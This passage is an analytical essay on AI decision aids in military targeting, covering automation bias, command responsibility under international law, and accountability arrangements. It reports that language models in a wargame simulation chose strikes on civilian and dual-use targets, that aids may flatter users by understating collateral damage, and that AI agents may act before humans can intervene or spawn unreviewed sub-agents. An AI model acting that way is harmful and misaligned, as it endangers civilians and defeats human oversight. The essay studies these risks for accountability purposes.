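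An unaided officer isn't a safe standard to measure an aid against. In the Air Force's DASH 3 experiment, the best software made viable plans about twice as often as people did. If that held in real operations, an officer who always insisted on her own plan would do more harm than one who always accepted the machine's. She would be easier to hold accountable, but that would do little for the people harmed by her plans.

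Brittain-Hale and Soldaat cite a 2024 review which found that people working with AI can outperform people working alone, but they argue that the benefit shrinks once people stop actively checking. The cadets' results fit that argument fairly well. It also suggests a simple precaution against anchoring. Wilcox and Metcalf recommend that staff officers think a problem through before they ask the machine about it, so that they have something of their own to compare with its answer.

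### What the models recommend

The harm from automation bias also depends on how often the recommendations are bad. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) tested this with three commercial language models. In each simulation, six fictional countries, all controlled by the same model, fought an air conflict over 14 turns. Each country could take up to three actions a turn from a menu of 30, which included diplomacy and de-escalation. Half the actions were strikes: five on military targets, five on civilian targets such as a hospital and a refugee camp, and five on dual-use sites such as ports and power plants, which serve both civilians and armed forces.

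Drinkall ran 30 simulations with each model. He also estimated the civilian casualties from each type of strike, using the average of three historical attacks.

| Model | Simulations with a civilian target struck | Civilian targets struck per simulation | Dual-use sites struck per simulation | Estimated casualties per civilian or dual-use strike, early to late turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5 | 16.7% | 0.90 | 14.77 | 12.5 to 23.3 |
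| GPT-4o | About a third | 1.50 | 16.83 | 13.4 to 22.0 |
| LLaMA-3.1 | 66.7% | 3.47 | 17.43 | 24.9 to 37.4 |

International humanitarian law requires forces to distinguish civilian objects from military ones, so choosing to attack a refugee camp is a plain violation. Almost any officer would reject that recommendation, even when tired. The dual-use strikes, which the models chose far more often, are a better test of an officer's judgement. Whether they are lawful depends on the military advantage and the expected harm to civilians, which an officer can't assess from the target's name alone.

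The estimated harm also rose for every model as the simulations went on. A gradual increase is hard to notice when each new list looks much like the last, and anchoring makes it harder, because the officer may compare today's strike with yesterday's instead of with what the law allows.

The numbers can't be applied directly to a headquarters. Drinkall acknowledges that making strikes half of the available options may have encouraged aggression. The models were acting as governments, not advising an officer, and he had no human players for comparison. The difference in civilian strikes between Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1 is statistically reliable, but GPT-4o's result isn't clearly different from either. All three models are now old, and nobody seems to have published the same test with 2026 models. Armed forces could run the test on each new model before installing it, as Drinkall intended.

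Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn in *AI Decision Support Systems* that an aid might underestimate collateral damage when an accurate estimate would get in the way of the mission, because models sometimes give users the answers they want. They expect this error to be harder to catch than a strike on a hospital. An officer who already favours a proposed strike would have no reason to check the estimate.

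### Does relying on an aid erode the skill of command?

Several writers argue that officers who rely on decision aids will gradually lose the ability to work without them. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat draw on the Prussian military theorist Carl von Clausewitz, who used the term *coup d'œil* for a commander's ability to see quickly what matters in a confused situation. Some of this ability is talent, but most officers develop it by making decisions with incomplete information. If an aid makes more of those decisions, officers will get less practice. Wilcox and Metcalf expect critical thinking to decline as users become dependent on the aids, and Rosen and Anderson-Samways list "deskilling" among the risks.

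The argument is reasonable, and it resembles Johnson's worry about junior officers. But none of these writers measured the loss, and the War College exercises and the 12-minute survey were too short to show it. Automation bias isn't evidence of it either, because an officer who accepts a bad plan from the software may still be as able as before to write a good one without it.

It also matters which skills an officer stops practising. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* observes that the systems that lighten people's mental load also encourage them to hand over judgements they should keep. A staff officer who no longer calculates fuel by hand loses a minor skill and gains time to think about the enemy, but that time is worth very little if she also stops asking whether the plan makes sense. An aid might even improve her judgement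 if she used it to test dozens of plans against a simulated opponent and had to explain each win or loss.

An armed force could test which of these happens. It could give a few hundred captains the same planning problem without software, then assign half to units that use a decision aid and half to units that don't. After a year, both groups would solve a new problem of similar difficulty, again without software, and assessors who didn't know which group each officer came from would mark the plans. Armies already run many planning exercises, so they would only have to turn the aid off for two of them and keep the marks.

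## Who is responsible when a decision is shared with a machine?

Officers who can no longer plan well without software still take formal responsibility for the proposals they approve. Suppose the brigade commander at the river uses an AI decision aid. It nominates a farmhouse as an enemy drone-control post, with a confidence score of 0.94, because radios transmit from it and vehicles come and go at night. She approves the strike, and her artillery destroys the house, killing 11 civilians. The radios and vehicles belonged to volunteers who were moving families out of the town.

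Lawyers would look separately at whether the officer who approved the attack is liable for that decision, whether she or her superiors are liable for crimes by subordinates, and what her state owes. The doctrine of "command responsibility" covers only subordinates' crimes, though people often use the term for all three questions. It is also the part of the law that fits an AI decision aid worst.

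### Ordering, supervising and paying

A commander who orders an unlawful attack takes part in the crime herself. Article 25 of the Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, covers people who order crimes. A prosecutor who relies on it doesn't have to prove that the commander supervised anyone badly. Approving a target is much the same as ordering the attack when the guns cannot fire without her approval.

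The prosecutor must prove a guilty state of mind, and carelessness is not enough under either the Rome Statute or Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that adds to the Geneva Conventions. Under the Rome Statute, attacking civilians is a war crime only if the commander intentionally directs the attack at them. Additional Protocol I requires that the commander act "wilfully". In the Galić case (2003), the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that this includes recklessness, which means seeing a serious risk and going ahead with indifference to it.

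Command responsibility allows a court to convict a commander for crimes she neither ordered nor wanted. The doctrine took its modern form in 1945, when an American military commission convicted General Tomoyuki Yamashita over atrocities by Japanese troops in the Philippines. His lawyers argued that American attacks had cut his communications, so he could neither know about the crimes nor stop them. The United States hanged him in 1946. Later treaties define more carefully what a commander must know.

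Under Article 91 of Additional Protocol I, a state is responsible for everything that members of its armed forces do, and it owes compensation for violations if the case demands it. This responsibility does not depend on first finding a guilty individual. The state is still responsible if a contractor's software picked the target, because its own officers chose to fire.

After the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, no court ever ruled on whether the crew, their superiors or the designers of the ship's Aegis combat system were at fault. Iran sued the United States at the International Court of Justice, but the two countries settled in 1996, and the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the victims' families without accepting liability. Families had also sued the US government and the companies that built Aegis, partly over its design. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), an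 American appeals court rejected the claims against both because they arose from combat.

### Why software is not a subordinate

Article 87 of Additional Protocol I requires commanders to prevent, suppress and report breaches by people under their command or control. They must also make sure those people know their legal duties. Under Article 86, a superior is responsible for a subordinate's breach if the superior knew about it, or had information that should have led to that conclusion, and failed to take all feasible measures to prevent or punish it.

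Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, a military commander is criminally responsible only if forces under the commander's effective control committed a crime within the court's jurisdiction, and the crime resulted from a failure to control them properly. Responsibility also requires that the commander knew or should have known about the crime and failed to take the necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or punish it, or to report it for prosecution.

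Which of the two knowledge tests applies can decide a case. In the Čelebići case (2001), the Yugoslavia tribunal held that a commander is liable only if information that would have put her on notice was available to her. An unread complaint that her targeting officers were knowingly approving civilian houses would count as such information. The "should have known" test is wider. In 2009, judges in the International Criminal Court's Bemba case took it to mean that commanders must seek out such information.

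| Element | Human subordinate | AI decision aid |
|---|---|---|
| Effective control | The commander can give him orders and discipline him | She can limit it or switch it off, but cannot punish it |
| Underlying crime | He can intend to attack civilians | It can make an error, but it cannot commit a crime |
| Knowledge | She knew, or should have known, about his crime | There is no crime for her to know about |
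| Prevention and punishment | She can stop him and report him to prosecutors | She can report the fault, but there is nobody to prosecute |
| Causation (Rome Statute only) | Her poor control led to his crime | Her poor control may have led to the error |

The case against the brigade commander fails on the second row of the table. The International Criminal Court tries only natural persons, and a model that misreads radio traffic has no criminal intent. Judges can't easily apply the doctrine to a model, because the Rome Statute forbids them to extend the definition of a crime by analogy.

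Command responsibility still covers the people who work with the aid. If an intelligence captain recognises the volunteers' vehicles and passes the nomination on anyway, he commits a crime, and the brigade commander is liable if she should have known and did nothing. But if the captain just failed to look, he was careless, which isn't a war crime, so command responsibility doesn't make her liable, however badly she supervised him.

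### Which countries the treaties bind

| States | Additional Protocol I | Rome Statute |
|---|---|---|
| Australia, France, Germany, Ukraine, United Kingdom | Party | Party |
| China, Russia | Party | Not a party |
| India, Iran, Israel, Turkey, United States | Not a party | Not a party |

Several of the countries that use AI most heavily in war are in the last row. They are still bound by the main duties, because customary law applies to states whether or not they have joined a treaty. A 2005 study by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) lists both command responsibility and the duty to take precautions as customary rules. The United States accepts both, though it interprets some details differently.

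The main thing non-members avoid is the International Criminal Court. It can try an American for a crime on a member's territory, but Iran is not a member. The court could judge an American strike there only if Iran accepted its jurisdiction or the UN Security Council, where the United States has a veto, referred the case.

### What she knew and what she could have checked

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I sets out the duty that best fits the farmhouse case. People who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target isn't civilian. They must choose methods that minimize civilian harm, and hold back if the expected harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. They must also cancel the attack if it becomes clear that the target isn't military. When the United Kingdom ratified the treaty, it defined "feasible" as what is practically possible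 given all the humanitarian and military circumstances at the time. If there is doubt about a house, Article 52 requires them to presume that it is civilian.

Four versions of the story, all with the same 11 deaths, have quite different results.

| Before she approved | Her criminal liability | Duty of precaution | Her state |
|---|---|---|---|
| An analyst told her the occupants were civilians | War crime | Breached | Responsible |
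| She ignored reports that the aid mistook rescue convoys for military ones | Possible, if recklessness is enough | Breached | Responsible |
| A drone could have looked within ten minutes, but nobody sent it | No war crime, though perhaps a disciplinary offence | Probably breached | Probably responsible |
| Two independent checks supported the nomination | None | Met | Disputed |

If she ignored the reports, the verdict may depend on where she is tried. Article 30 of the Rome Statute requires a person to mean to cause a consequence, or to be aware that it will happen in the ordinary course of events. A commander who thinks that the aid may be wrong lacks that awareness. A national court applying the "wilfully" test could convict her on evidence that the International Criminal Court would probably find insufficient.

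The last row is the hard case. Some lawyers think that if she took every feasible precaution, nobody broke the law and the state owes nothing, though it may choose to pay. Others think that a state breaks the law when it mistakenly attacks civilians, whatever its officers believed.

A known error rate complicates the question of what a commander knew. If a score of 0.94 really were the chance that a target nomination was right, a commander who approved 1,000 such nominations would expect about 60 to be wrong, without knowing which. It would then be very hard for her to describe each mistake as a surprise, or to call the score sufficient verification by itself. Expecting errors still isn't the same as intending to hit civilians, since every army that fires shells knows that some will go astray.

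Article 57 also applies to people other than the one who approves a strike. Its word "plan" arguably covers the staff officers who set the aid's confidence threshold or decide that nobody will check scores above 0.9. Armed forces have disagreed about how far down the chain of command the duty goes. Switzerland originally declared that the main duties bound only commanders of battalions and larger units, then withdrew the declaration in 2005. If AI does move decisions down to companies, captains who approve strikes will have a legal duty that Switzerland once limited to commanders of larger units.

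### The reasonable commander and an aid that nobody can inspect

Courts judge a commander by what a reasonable commander would have done with the information available at the time. General Lothar Rendulic burned houses across northern Norway in 1944 because he expected Soviet troops to pursue him. They didn't, but in 1948 an American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted him on that charge because the threat had looked real to him when he gave the order.

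A closer precedent is NATO's 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which killed three people. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) had nominated the building as a target, believing it was a Yugoslav military supply office, and the databases that should have revealed the mistake still listed the embassy at its old address. A committee advising the Yugoslavia tribunal's prosecutor concluded in 2000 that neither the aircrew nor senior leaders should be held criminally responsible, because another agency had given them wrong information. The United States paid China $28 million for the building and $4.5 million for the dead and injured. The CIA dismissed one officer and disciplined six others.

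If a commander can reasonably rely on another agency, she can presumably rely on a machine, at least sometimes. She already relies on radars and informers, though she can't inspect a radar's circuits or an informer's memory. Her reliance is reasonable if she has evidence that the source has been right in similar conditions and some idea of when it goes wrong. A radar's faults are fairly well understood and don't change much from one valley to the next, but a model with an excellent record in one town may fail in another because the people there use radios differently.

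In *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, a chapter published by a US defence institute in Hawaii, Filler would require commanders to have "epistemic competence" before they authorise an operation that uses AI. They would need to know the limits of the system's training data, how it is likely to fail and the conditions in which it is reliable. In his view, a commander who can't explain these things has not earned the authority to delegate lethal action to the system.

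This is a good standard for the officers who bring an aid into service, because they have months to study it. It is much harder on the officer who receives the aid already installed. She depends on a test report that may be secret, out of date or the supplier's property. If the report exists and she ignored it, the fault is hers. If nobody wrote one, she can still refuse to strike on the aid's recommendation alone, but most of the blame should fall on whoever put the aid in her headquarters without a report.

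The reasonable commander standard can also count against someone who ignores a machine, as the crew of the Vincennes did. Filler accepts that a commander who chooses a cruder human process over a more precise system may be choosing avoidable harm. Following common practice does not necessarily protect the commander. In 1932 an American appeals court held tugboat owners liable for losing barges in a storm because their tugs had no working radios to receive the forecast, even though few tugs had them. By the same reasoning, a court could find a whole army careless for approving targets based on a score, or for leaving a proven safeguard switched off.

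### Ninety seconds at 02:47

Another article on The Cove describes how little of this standard militaries have written down. In the article, an Australian commander receives a target recommendation from a coalition partner's AI model at 02:47. The target is one of seven on a list, and the recommendation has a confidence score of 0.94. Intelligence staff whom the commander has never met have spent sixteen hours studying the target's movements. The commander has ninety seconds to authorise the strike, and the legal officer has thirty seconds to give advice.

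No standing procedure covers the situation, so the commander invents one. Over the radio, the commander asks the legal officer whether they are applying the partner's standard or Australia's, then makes up a question to test the partner's intelligence staff. The commander authorises the strike. It goes as planned, and the commander thinks about it for the next six months.

The article criticises Australia for publishing an AI policy for defence in March 2026 without an accompanying operational standard. The policy requires uses of AI to be lawful, follow values-based principles and have proportionate controls. These requirements are little help to an officer who has ninety seconds to make a decision. Australian commanders in a coalition therefore tend to work to whichever standard the partner has built into its targeting tool, though they answer to Australian law.

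Article 57 already applies to the strike, but Australia has no agreed account of which checks are feasible in ninety seconds. The answer depends partly on why the commander has only ninety seconds. If a missile launcher is about to fire on a town, a brief check may be all that is possible. If headquarters set the deadline to get through its list by dawn, the commander could have had more time, and whoever set that pace chose to make verification infeasible.

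The article's remedies include a short script for the legal officer. The first question is whether the target is lawful "on the verification we hold, independent of the AI". For the farmhouse, the answer would have been no. At 02:47 the answer is less clear, because the sixteen hours of surveillance might be independent evidence or might be what the model used to produce its score. Even if the score were accurate, and each of the seven targets on the list had an independent 94% chance of being correct, the chance of at least one mistake would be about 35%.

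The article ends by reminding officers that they can refuse to strike. This is legally correct because Article 57 contains no duty to strike, but refusing may be hard when a partner's lawyer is waiting on the second radio.

### Is there a responsibility gap?

In two of the four farmhouse versions, 11 people die but nobody commits a war crime. Philosophers have debated for more than twenty years whether machines that learn make such outcomes unavoidable.

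Andreas Matthias named the problem in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). He started from the ordinary view that people are responsible for what they do only if they understand the relevant facts and control what happens. The maker of a conventional machine can predict its behaviour, and an operator who follows the manual can pass the blame for a fault to the maker. But a machine that learns can change its own rules while it operates. Its maker can no longer predict what it will do and its operator can't control it, so neither deserves the blame. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept that nobody will be responsible for some of the harm they cause.

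Robert Sparrow applied this to war in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered. Blaming the programmers would be unfair if they had warned that the aircraft would sometimes choose badly. The commander sent the aircraft but did not choose the target, and the more autonomous the aircraft is, the less its choices are the commander's. Punishing the machine makes no sense unless it can suffer. Sparrow held that a just war requires somebody to be responsible for each death, and concluded that using such weapons would be unethical.

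Responsibility is easier to assign with an AI decision aid than with Sparrow's aircraft. The brigade commander could have refused to fire on the farmhouse, so she had the control that Matthias thought was missing, though she may have lacked knowledge. Some of that ignorance would be nobody's fault, but armies have always killed people through blameless mistakes, such as relying on a wrong map. The new worry is that AI could make such mistakes much more common, or make culpable ignorance look blameless.

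The kind of responsibility that is missing also matters. A criminal conviction requires a guilty mind, as it should, but an armed force can remove a commander on much weaker grounds, and military law can punish negligence. Filler recalls that a US Navy captain can lose her command if her crew negligently collides with another ship while she is asleep. She is not a criminal, but she had to build a crew that could sail safely without her. A general whose targeting staff have stopped checking target nominations could lose his job for the same reason.

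### Many hands and the nearest operator

Suppose investigators trace the farmhouse strike back through everyone who contributed to it. The supplier's engineers trained the aid on data from another war. A testing office tried it in open country. A procurement official accepted a late report so that the aid would arrive before the offensive, and a colonel ruled that scores above 0.9 needed no second look. The captain looked anyway, but for less than a minute. Each choice was defensible at the time, and if any one of them had been different, the farmhouse might not have been hit.

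The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in 1980, writing about government officials. He rejected both blaming only the person at the top and blaming the whole organisation, because either can let the people who did the damage escape blame. He wanted to judge each official on what they contributed and on what they could have known and done. That works well enough when someone's contribution was clearly bad, but poorly when several small, reasonable compromises add up to a disaster, unless it was someone's job to notice their combined effect.

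In her paper *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that blame in automated systems tends to fall on the nearest operator. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, but in an automated system, she wrote, the human absorbs the blame and protects the technology. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A light on the control panel went out when the system signaled a valve to close, whether or not the valve had closed. Partly because of that light, operators misread the state of the reactor, and much of the early blame fell on them.

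In a similar later case, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 while its safety driver was looking away from the road. Prosecutors declined to charge Uber but charged the driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She was at fault, but Uber had given one person the tedious job of watching a car that usually drove itself, and had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking while Uber's system was driving.

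A captain who clicks "approve" is in much the same position. The chain of command ought to protect her by keeping her superiors accountable too, but Filler sees a risk that senior leaders will claim they had too little knowledge or control, so that accountability shifts from the top of the chain to the bottom. He compares this to a car wash from which violence emerges looking technically authorised.

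One response to the problem of many hands is to compensate victims without first establishing who was at fault. In *War Torts* (2016), the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof proposed making states liable for serious harm from autonomous weapons even when nobody meant to break the law, much as some countries make companies in dangerous industries pay for accidents whether or not they were careless. This would have helped the families of those killed on Flight 655. It would also give finance ministries a reason to ask how often a decision aid is wrong. However, a state could treat the payments as a running cost and keep the same officers and software in place.

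### Filler's replies

Filler argues that AI doesn't create an accountability gap by itself, and that any gap comes from an institution's deliberate or negligent choice. He doesn't find the opacity of AI especially troubling, because human decisions under stress have always been opaque. An officer's memory of why she approved a target fades and may be biased in her favor. A computer can record what information she received, which options she rejected and when, giving investigators better evidence against her than they had before.

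This is persuasive about the officer but less so about the machine. A log can show that the farmhouse appeared at the top of the list at 21:14 and that she opened no other image before approving it at 21:15. It won't necessarily show why the aid ranked the farmhouse first. The log may even strengthen Elish's point, because it records the captain's one-minute check in detail but not the meeting six months earlier where somebody decided that one minute was enough. Filler himself warns that being able to trace a decision is not the same as holding someone accountable for it.

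His stronger reply is that people are at fault as soon as they authorise a system whose effects they can't foresee, whatever it goes on to do. The law requires commanders to foresee the effects of using a weapon, but it doesn't require the weapon to have intentions. A simple, predictable system may therefore be a better choice than a cleverer one that nobody understands. Matthias assumed that a machine's unpredictability excuses its users, but Filler thinks they are at fault for choosing to rely on an unpredictable one.

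The reply fails in one kind of case. An aid may pass every reasonable test and behave predictably for a year, then misidentify rescue volunteers because no tester had considered them. Nobody authorised a system that seemed unpredictable. Filler could answer that this is an ordinary tragic accident. That seems right for a single strike on a farmhouse, but less so if the army keeps using the aid without investigating, because the first strike made the failure foreseeable.

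Filler also divides responsibility among developers, who answer for foreseeable design flaws, operators, who answer for how they use the system, commanders, who answer for authorising it, and states, which answer for the laws and institutions around it. He argues that this clarifies accountability instead of diluting it. It can if these responsibilities are assigned before a strike. If investigators have to work them out afterwards, the engineer will blame the colonel who set the threshold, while the colonel will cite the test results.

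### The American and United Nations wordings

Governments have set out briefly what people must do when machines help to use force, and The Cove's article collects the main statements.

| Who uses it | Wording |
|---|---|
| United States | "Appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" |
| United Kingdom | "Appropriate human oversight" |
| NATO | "Appropriate levels of judgment and care", with clear human responsibility |
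| A group of 42 states at the UN talks | "Meaningful human control" |

The American phrase comes from Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. The Pentagon reissued it in January 2023, and The Cove's article still cites it as the American standard in 2026. The directive requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise that judgement. It does not require a person to approve each shot, and the word "appropriate" lets the Pentagon decide how much judgement is enough. It covers weapon systems, so it has little to do with a program that ranks targets for a human to approve. It is also an internal policy, so breaching it could end an officer's career but wouldn't by itself be a war crime.

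States have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts arms such as mines and incendiary weapons. On 4 September 2026, the convention's group of experts agreed by consensus on a definition of lethal autonomous weapon systems. According to EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), such a system is a combination of weapons and technology "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" with lethal results, without intervention by a human operator.

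The legal scholar Aurel Sari, who wrote the EJIL: Talk! analysis, is not certain that the brigade commander's intervention keeps her aid outside the definition. The definition depends on what a system can do, and its parts need only be "operating together", whereas earlier drafts required them to be functionally integrated. A network could link drones, an analysis program and guns in different combinations from one hour to the next. Taken literally, the definition might include the analysis program because it could supply information to a weapon that fires by itself. States that have joined Additional Protocol I might then have to give the program the legal review that Article 36 requires for new weapons. The group's chair maintained that "operating together" means the same as the earlier wording.

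The *Rolling text* (2025), a working draft from the GGE on LAWS, said that "responsibility and accountability cannot be transferred to machines". It would have required states to ensure individual accountability, including by keeping autonomous weapons within a responsible chain of human command. It also called for interfaces that people can understand and effective ways to investigate possible violations. In its *Statement on Box V* (2026), the campaign group Stop Killer Robots welcomed the sentence about machines but argued that accountability is possible only if people have meaningful control over the weapons. Making a person responsible at each level of the chain is not enough if none of those people could affect the outcome.

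The chair told a preparatory meeting that the final report includes measures on responsibility and accountability, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. But Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the final version lost its references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability after Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes. Filler's two replies depend on two of those properties, because commanders can foresee a system's effects only if it is predictable, and investigators can use its records only if its decisions are traceable.

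The dispute over human control is partly about whether the law already requires it. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the United States argued in 2025 that "context-appropriate human judgment and control" was a new term and not a requirement of humanitarian law. Russia accepts that human control matters but wants each state to choose its form, and sees no convincing case for new restrictions. If control is only one way of complying with existing duties, a commander who gives it up does not break the law for that reason alone. A prosecutor would still have to show that she failed to verify the target or take some other precaution.

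The review conference ended early on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that the states gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal status, and that it could still become a binding protocol. The ICRC regretted the missed opportunity and noted that 163 states had backed negotiations in a General Assembly committee the month before.

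## Which arrangements spread decisions and keep someone answerable?

Without a binding treaty, each armed force must work out which decisions a machine or a junior officer may make before a commander gets involved. The table lists six arrangements that forces already use or that researchers propose. A force can combine them, because some apply before an AI decision aid enters service, some while it is in use and some afterwards. The times are rough estimates, since nobody seems to have published measurements.

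| Arrangement | Decisions it spreads | Who answers | Evidence it leaves | Cost in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written limits | Routine approvals, to junior officers | The officer who acts and the commander who set the limits | The signed limits | Hours to draft, little afterwards |
| Command by negation | Actions in one field, such as air defence | The subordinate who acts and the superior who could have stopped it | A notice of each action | Almost none unless the superior objects |
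| Accountable Officer | The choice of controls for each AI system | One named official | Signed statements of risk and handover documents | Days at each handover |
| Meaningful human command | How a machine carries out its mission | The commander who gave the mission | The order and the machine's reports | Minutes to brief the machine |
| Records | None directly, though they make delegation easier to check | Whoever made each recorded decision | What the aid recommended and what people did about it | Seconds if automatic, hours to read |
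| Independent review | None; it settles which aids commanders may use | The reviewers and the official who accepts their findings | Test results and legal opinions | Months, and more after each update |

### Limits in writing

A commander can write down who may act on which recommendation. The brigade commander might allow her battery commander to fire at any enemy gun the aid finds in open country, but reserve for herself any decision to fire on a building. CSET advises commanders to set the time, place and context in which their forces may use an aid, and to prepare them to adjust its settings as conditions change.

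Annett and Giordano (2025), in *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, would limit software according to its task. Software that combines intelligence would have more freedom, while designating or attacking a target would require immediate human approval. They accept that this takes time but expect better judgement. They are right to be strict about targeting, but perhaps too relaxed about combining intelligence, because that step also affects what the approving officer sees. Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Losing the Loop*, add checkpoints where a person must decide before an operation escalates past a set threshold. Neither article reports a test of its proposals.

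Armed forces have long limited people in this way, through rules of engagement that set out when soldiers may fire. A soldier who breaks the rules has to explain why, and investigators can use them to judge whether the commander who signed them delegated too much.

Written limits fail when they leave something out. An order that forbids strikes within 200 metres of any school on the map does not protect a school that opened last month and has not been mapped. An officer might notice children in the drone footage and hold her fire, but software that checks only the map would let the strike go ahead. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) propose turning limits into code that checks each action before an AI agent takes it, and allows it, refuses it or sends it to a person. They acknowledge that the code would not constrain an agent on anything the drafters forgot to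 include.

### Acting unless overruled

The US Navy often uses command by negation. An admiral in charge of a group of ships makes one officer responsible for air defence, another for hunting submarines, and so on. Each officer acts without asking first and tells the admiral, who intervenes only to stop something. This suits ships because a missile may leave no time to ask permission and wait for a reply. The Australian Army Research Centre says "command by veto" means substantially the same thing, and that both American joint doctrine and Australian maritime doctrine use the term "command by negation".

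The officer who took an action answers for it, and so does the admiral who knew about it and let it continue. But the admiral's silence counts as consent only if the admiral had time to read and understand the notice. Suppose six officers each send one notice a minute, and each notice takes 15 seconds to understand. The admiral would need 90 seconds to get through each minute's notices, so some would go unread, and silence about those would not be consent.

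AI agents make it harder to keep someone answerable because they act so quickly. Modern War Institute argues that if a system finishes an action before anyone can intervene, it has in practice acted without authority, and the commander "owns the consequence but never owned the decision". One remedy is to make the agent wait, perhaps for 30 seconds, before it acts. The delay gives up some speed, so it makes most sense for actions that are hard to undo, such as firing a shell, and less sense for ones that can be reversed, such as changing a drone's course.

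Jamming creates another difficulty, because it stops a superior from vetoing a decision while the subordinate still has permission to act. The navy accepts this risk with trained officers, who can be ordered to explain themselves later, but it has much less reason to accept it with an AI agent.

Automated air defence is the closest thing to a real test with machines. A crew can let Aegis or Patriot fire within limits set beforehand and step in to stop it. After the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that the army had trained its crews to trust the software. That training discouraged crews from stepping in, even though they still could.

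### One named official

Australia requires a named person to answer for each military use of AI. The Department of Defence's *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2026) calls this person the Accountable Officer. The officer can delegate but, like a commander, stays accountable afterward, and must document each delegation. Other officials remain accountable for their own contributions.

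The Accountable Officer changes as a system moves from purchase into service. Before handing over, the outgoing officer has to record and accept the system's risks, limitations and controls, and explain them to the successor. In the farmhouse case, someone would have had to accept in writing that test evidence was missing and warn the next officer about it. This requirement would make it someone's job to notice when small compromises add up.

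The officer also has some real power, without which they would mainly be someone to blame. This includes the choice of how people supervise the system and the duty to make sure that users have enough training.

The Australian Department of Defence's policy gives capability managers, capability sponsors and design authorities as examples of Accountable Officers. These officials buy, run or design equipment and don't usually approve strikes. After a bad strike, the Accountable Officer would answer for the aid and the commander for relying on it. The policy does not explain how to divide the blame between an official who accepted a known weakness and a commander who never heard about it. Australia published the policy in March 2026, and there seems to be no public case yet of an Accountable Officer having to answer for a failure.

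Blycha and colleagues would build the officer's name and authority into the software and record each handover there. They would also let a force require two approvals for certain kinds of strike, one from a commander and one from a legal officer, through separately run systems. This would prevent one hacked account from authorising such a strike, but it would protect much less against false information that both officers see.

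### Orders for a machine

Hepworth and colleagues propose "meaningful human command", in which a commander gives a machine a purpose and limits, and the machine works out how to carry out the mission. They offer this as an alternative to "meaningful human control", which they take to mean that a person directly oversees the machine and can intervene. An enemy can break such control by jamming the link between the person and the machine.

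In their fictional example, a wounded soldier needs surgery, and enemy missiles keep rescue aircraft away. The commander decides to send the soldier to hospital in an uncrewed ground vehicle, which offers three routes. The commander picks one under tree cover and tells the vehicle to prioritize concealment over speed. If a change of route would add more than 5% to the journey, the vehicle must notify the commander and recommend what to do.

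A fallen tree then blocks the track, and the way round it adds 7%. The vehicle tries to send a message but can't because it is in a dead zone, so it takes the detour anyway. By the time the commander approves, the vehicle is partway round. The soldier reaches the hospital alive.

The story ends well, but the approval came too late to decide anything. The original order did not say whether the vehicle should wait for a reply, and Hepworth and colleagues let it relax its limits once the link failed. Blycha and colleagues make the opposite choice in their own fictional exercise, where an onboard chip enforces a search-and-rescue drone's limits and the drone's authority lapses when it reaches them.

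When a machine loses contact, neither stopping nor continuing is right for every mission. If a vehicle carrying a patient stops, the patient may die, while an armed drone that stops looking for targets will usually do less harm than one that attacks the wrong people. The order should therefore specify what each machine does when it loses contact, based on the harm that stopping would cause.

Mission command also loses a source of accountability when the subordinate is a machine, because delegating to a vehicle doesn't make a second person accountable, as delegating to an officer does. Hepworth and colleagues want to ensure accountability through team-based controls at "the gestalt level of a military unit". This is hard to reconcile with Australian doctrine, which gives command to an individual and never to a group. Their example works better than their theory because its commander keeps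 ultimate authority over the mission and can answer for the order, the limits and the choice to trust the vehicle.

### When a machine passes on its authority

Hepworth and colleagues would also let a machine divide its mission into parts and delegate them to other machines. This conflicts with an old common-law rule that a person acting on someone else's behalf may not pass that authority on without that person's express or implied permission. The rule protects people's choice of whose judgement to rely on. An estate agent can't hand a client's sale to a stranger, but he can ask an assistant to post the letters, because posting them takes no judgement.

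The rule doesn't bind software, because an AI agent is not an agent in the legal sense. Blycha and colleagues propose an equivalent rule for AI agents. They think the reason for the rule may be even stronger with software, which can create new agents faster than anyone can review them. If a commander chooses one agent and it creates five others, each of those creates five, and each of those creates five more, the commander has chosen only one of the 156 agents (1 + 5 + 25 + 125).

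Under the proposal, an agent's written instructions would state whether it may delegate and how far. Each new agent would receive a digital credential derived from its creator's, with no more authority than the creator had. Cancelling the first agent's authority would cancel that of every agent beneath it, and a record would link them all to one responsible person. The brigade commander could, for example, allow an agent to create one helper for each of her six drones, but forbid the helpers from creating other agents or requesting artillery.

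Limits have to cover the agents' combined requests as well as each agent's own, because ten agents that may each request five shells can request 50 in total. A cancellation cannot reach an agent that is out of contact, which is a good reason to make its authority expire at a set time or place. Blycha and colleagues include both a combined limit and an expiry in their scheme, but no armed force seems to have tested it.

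### Records and reviews

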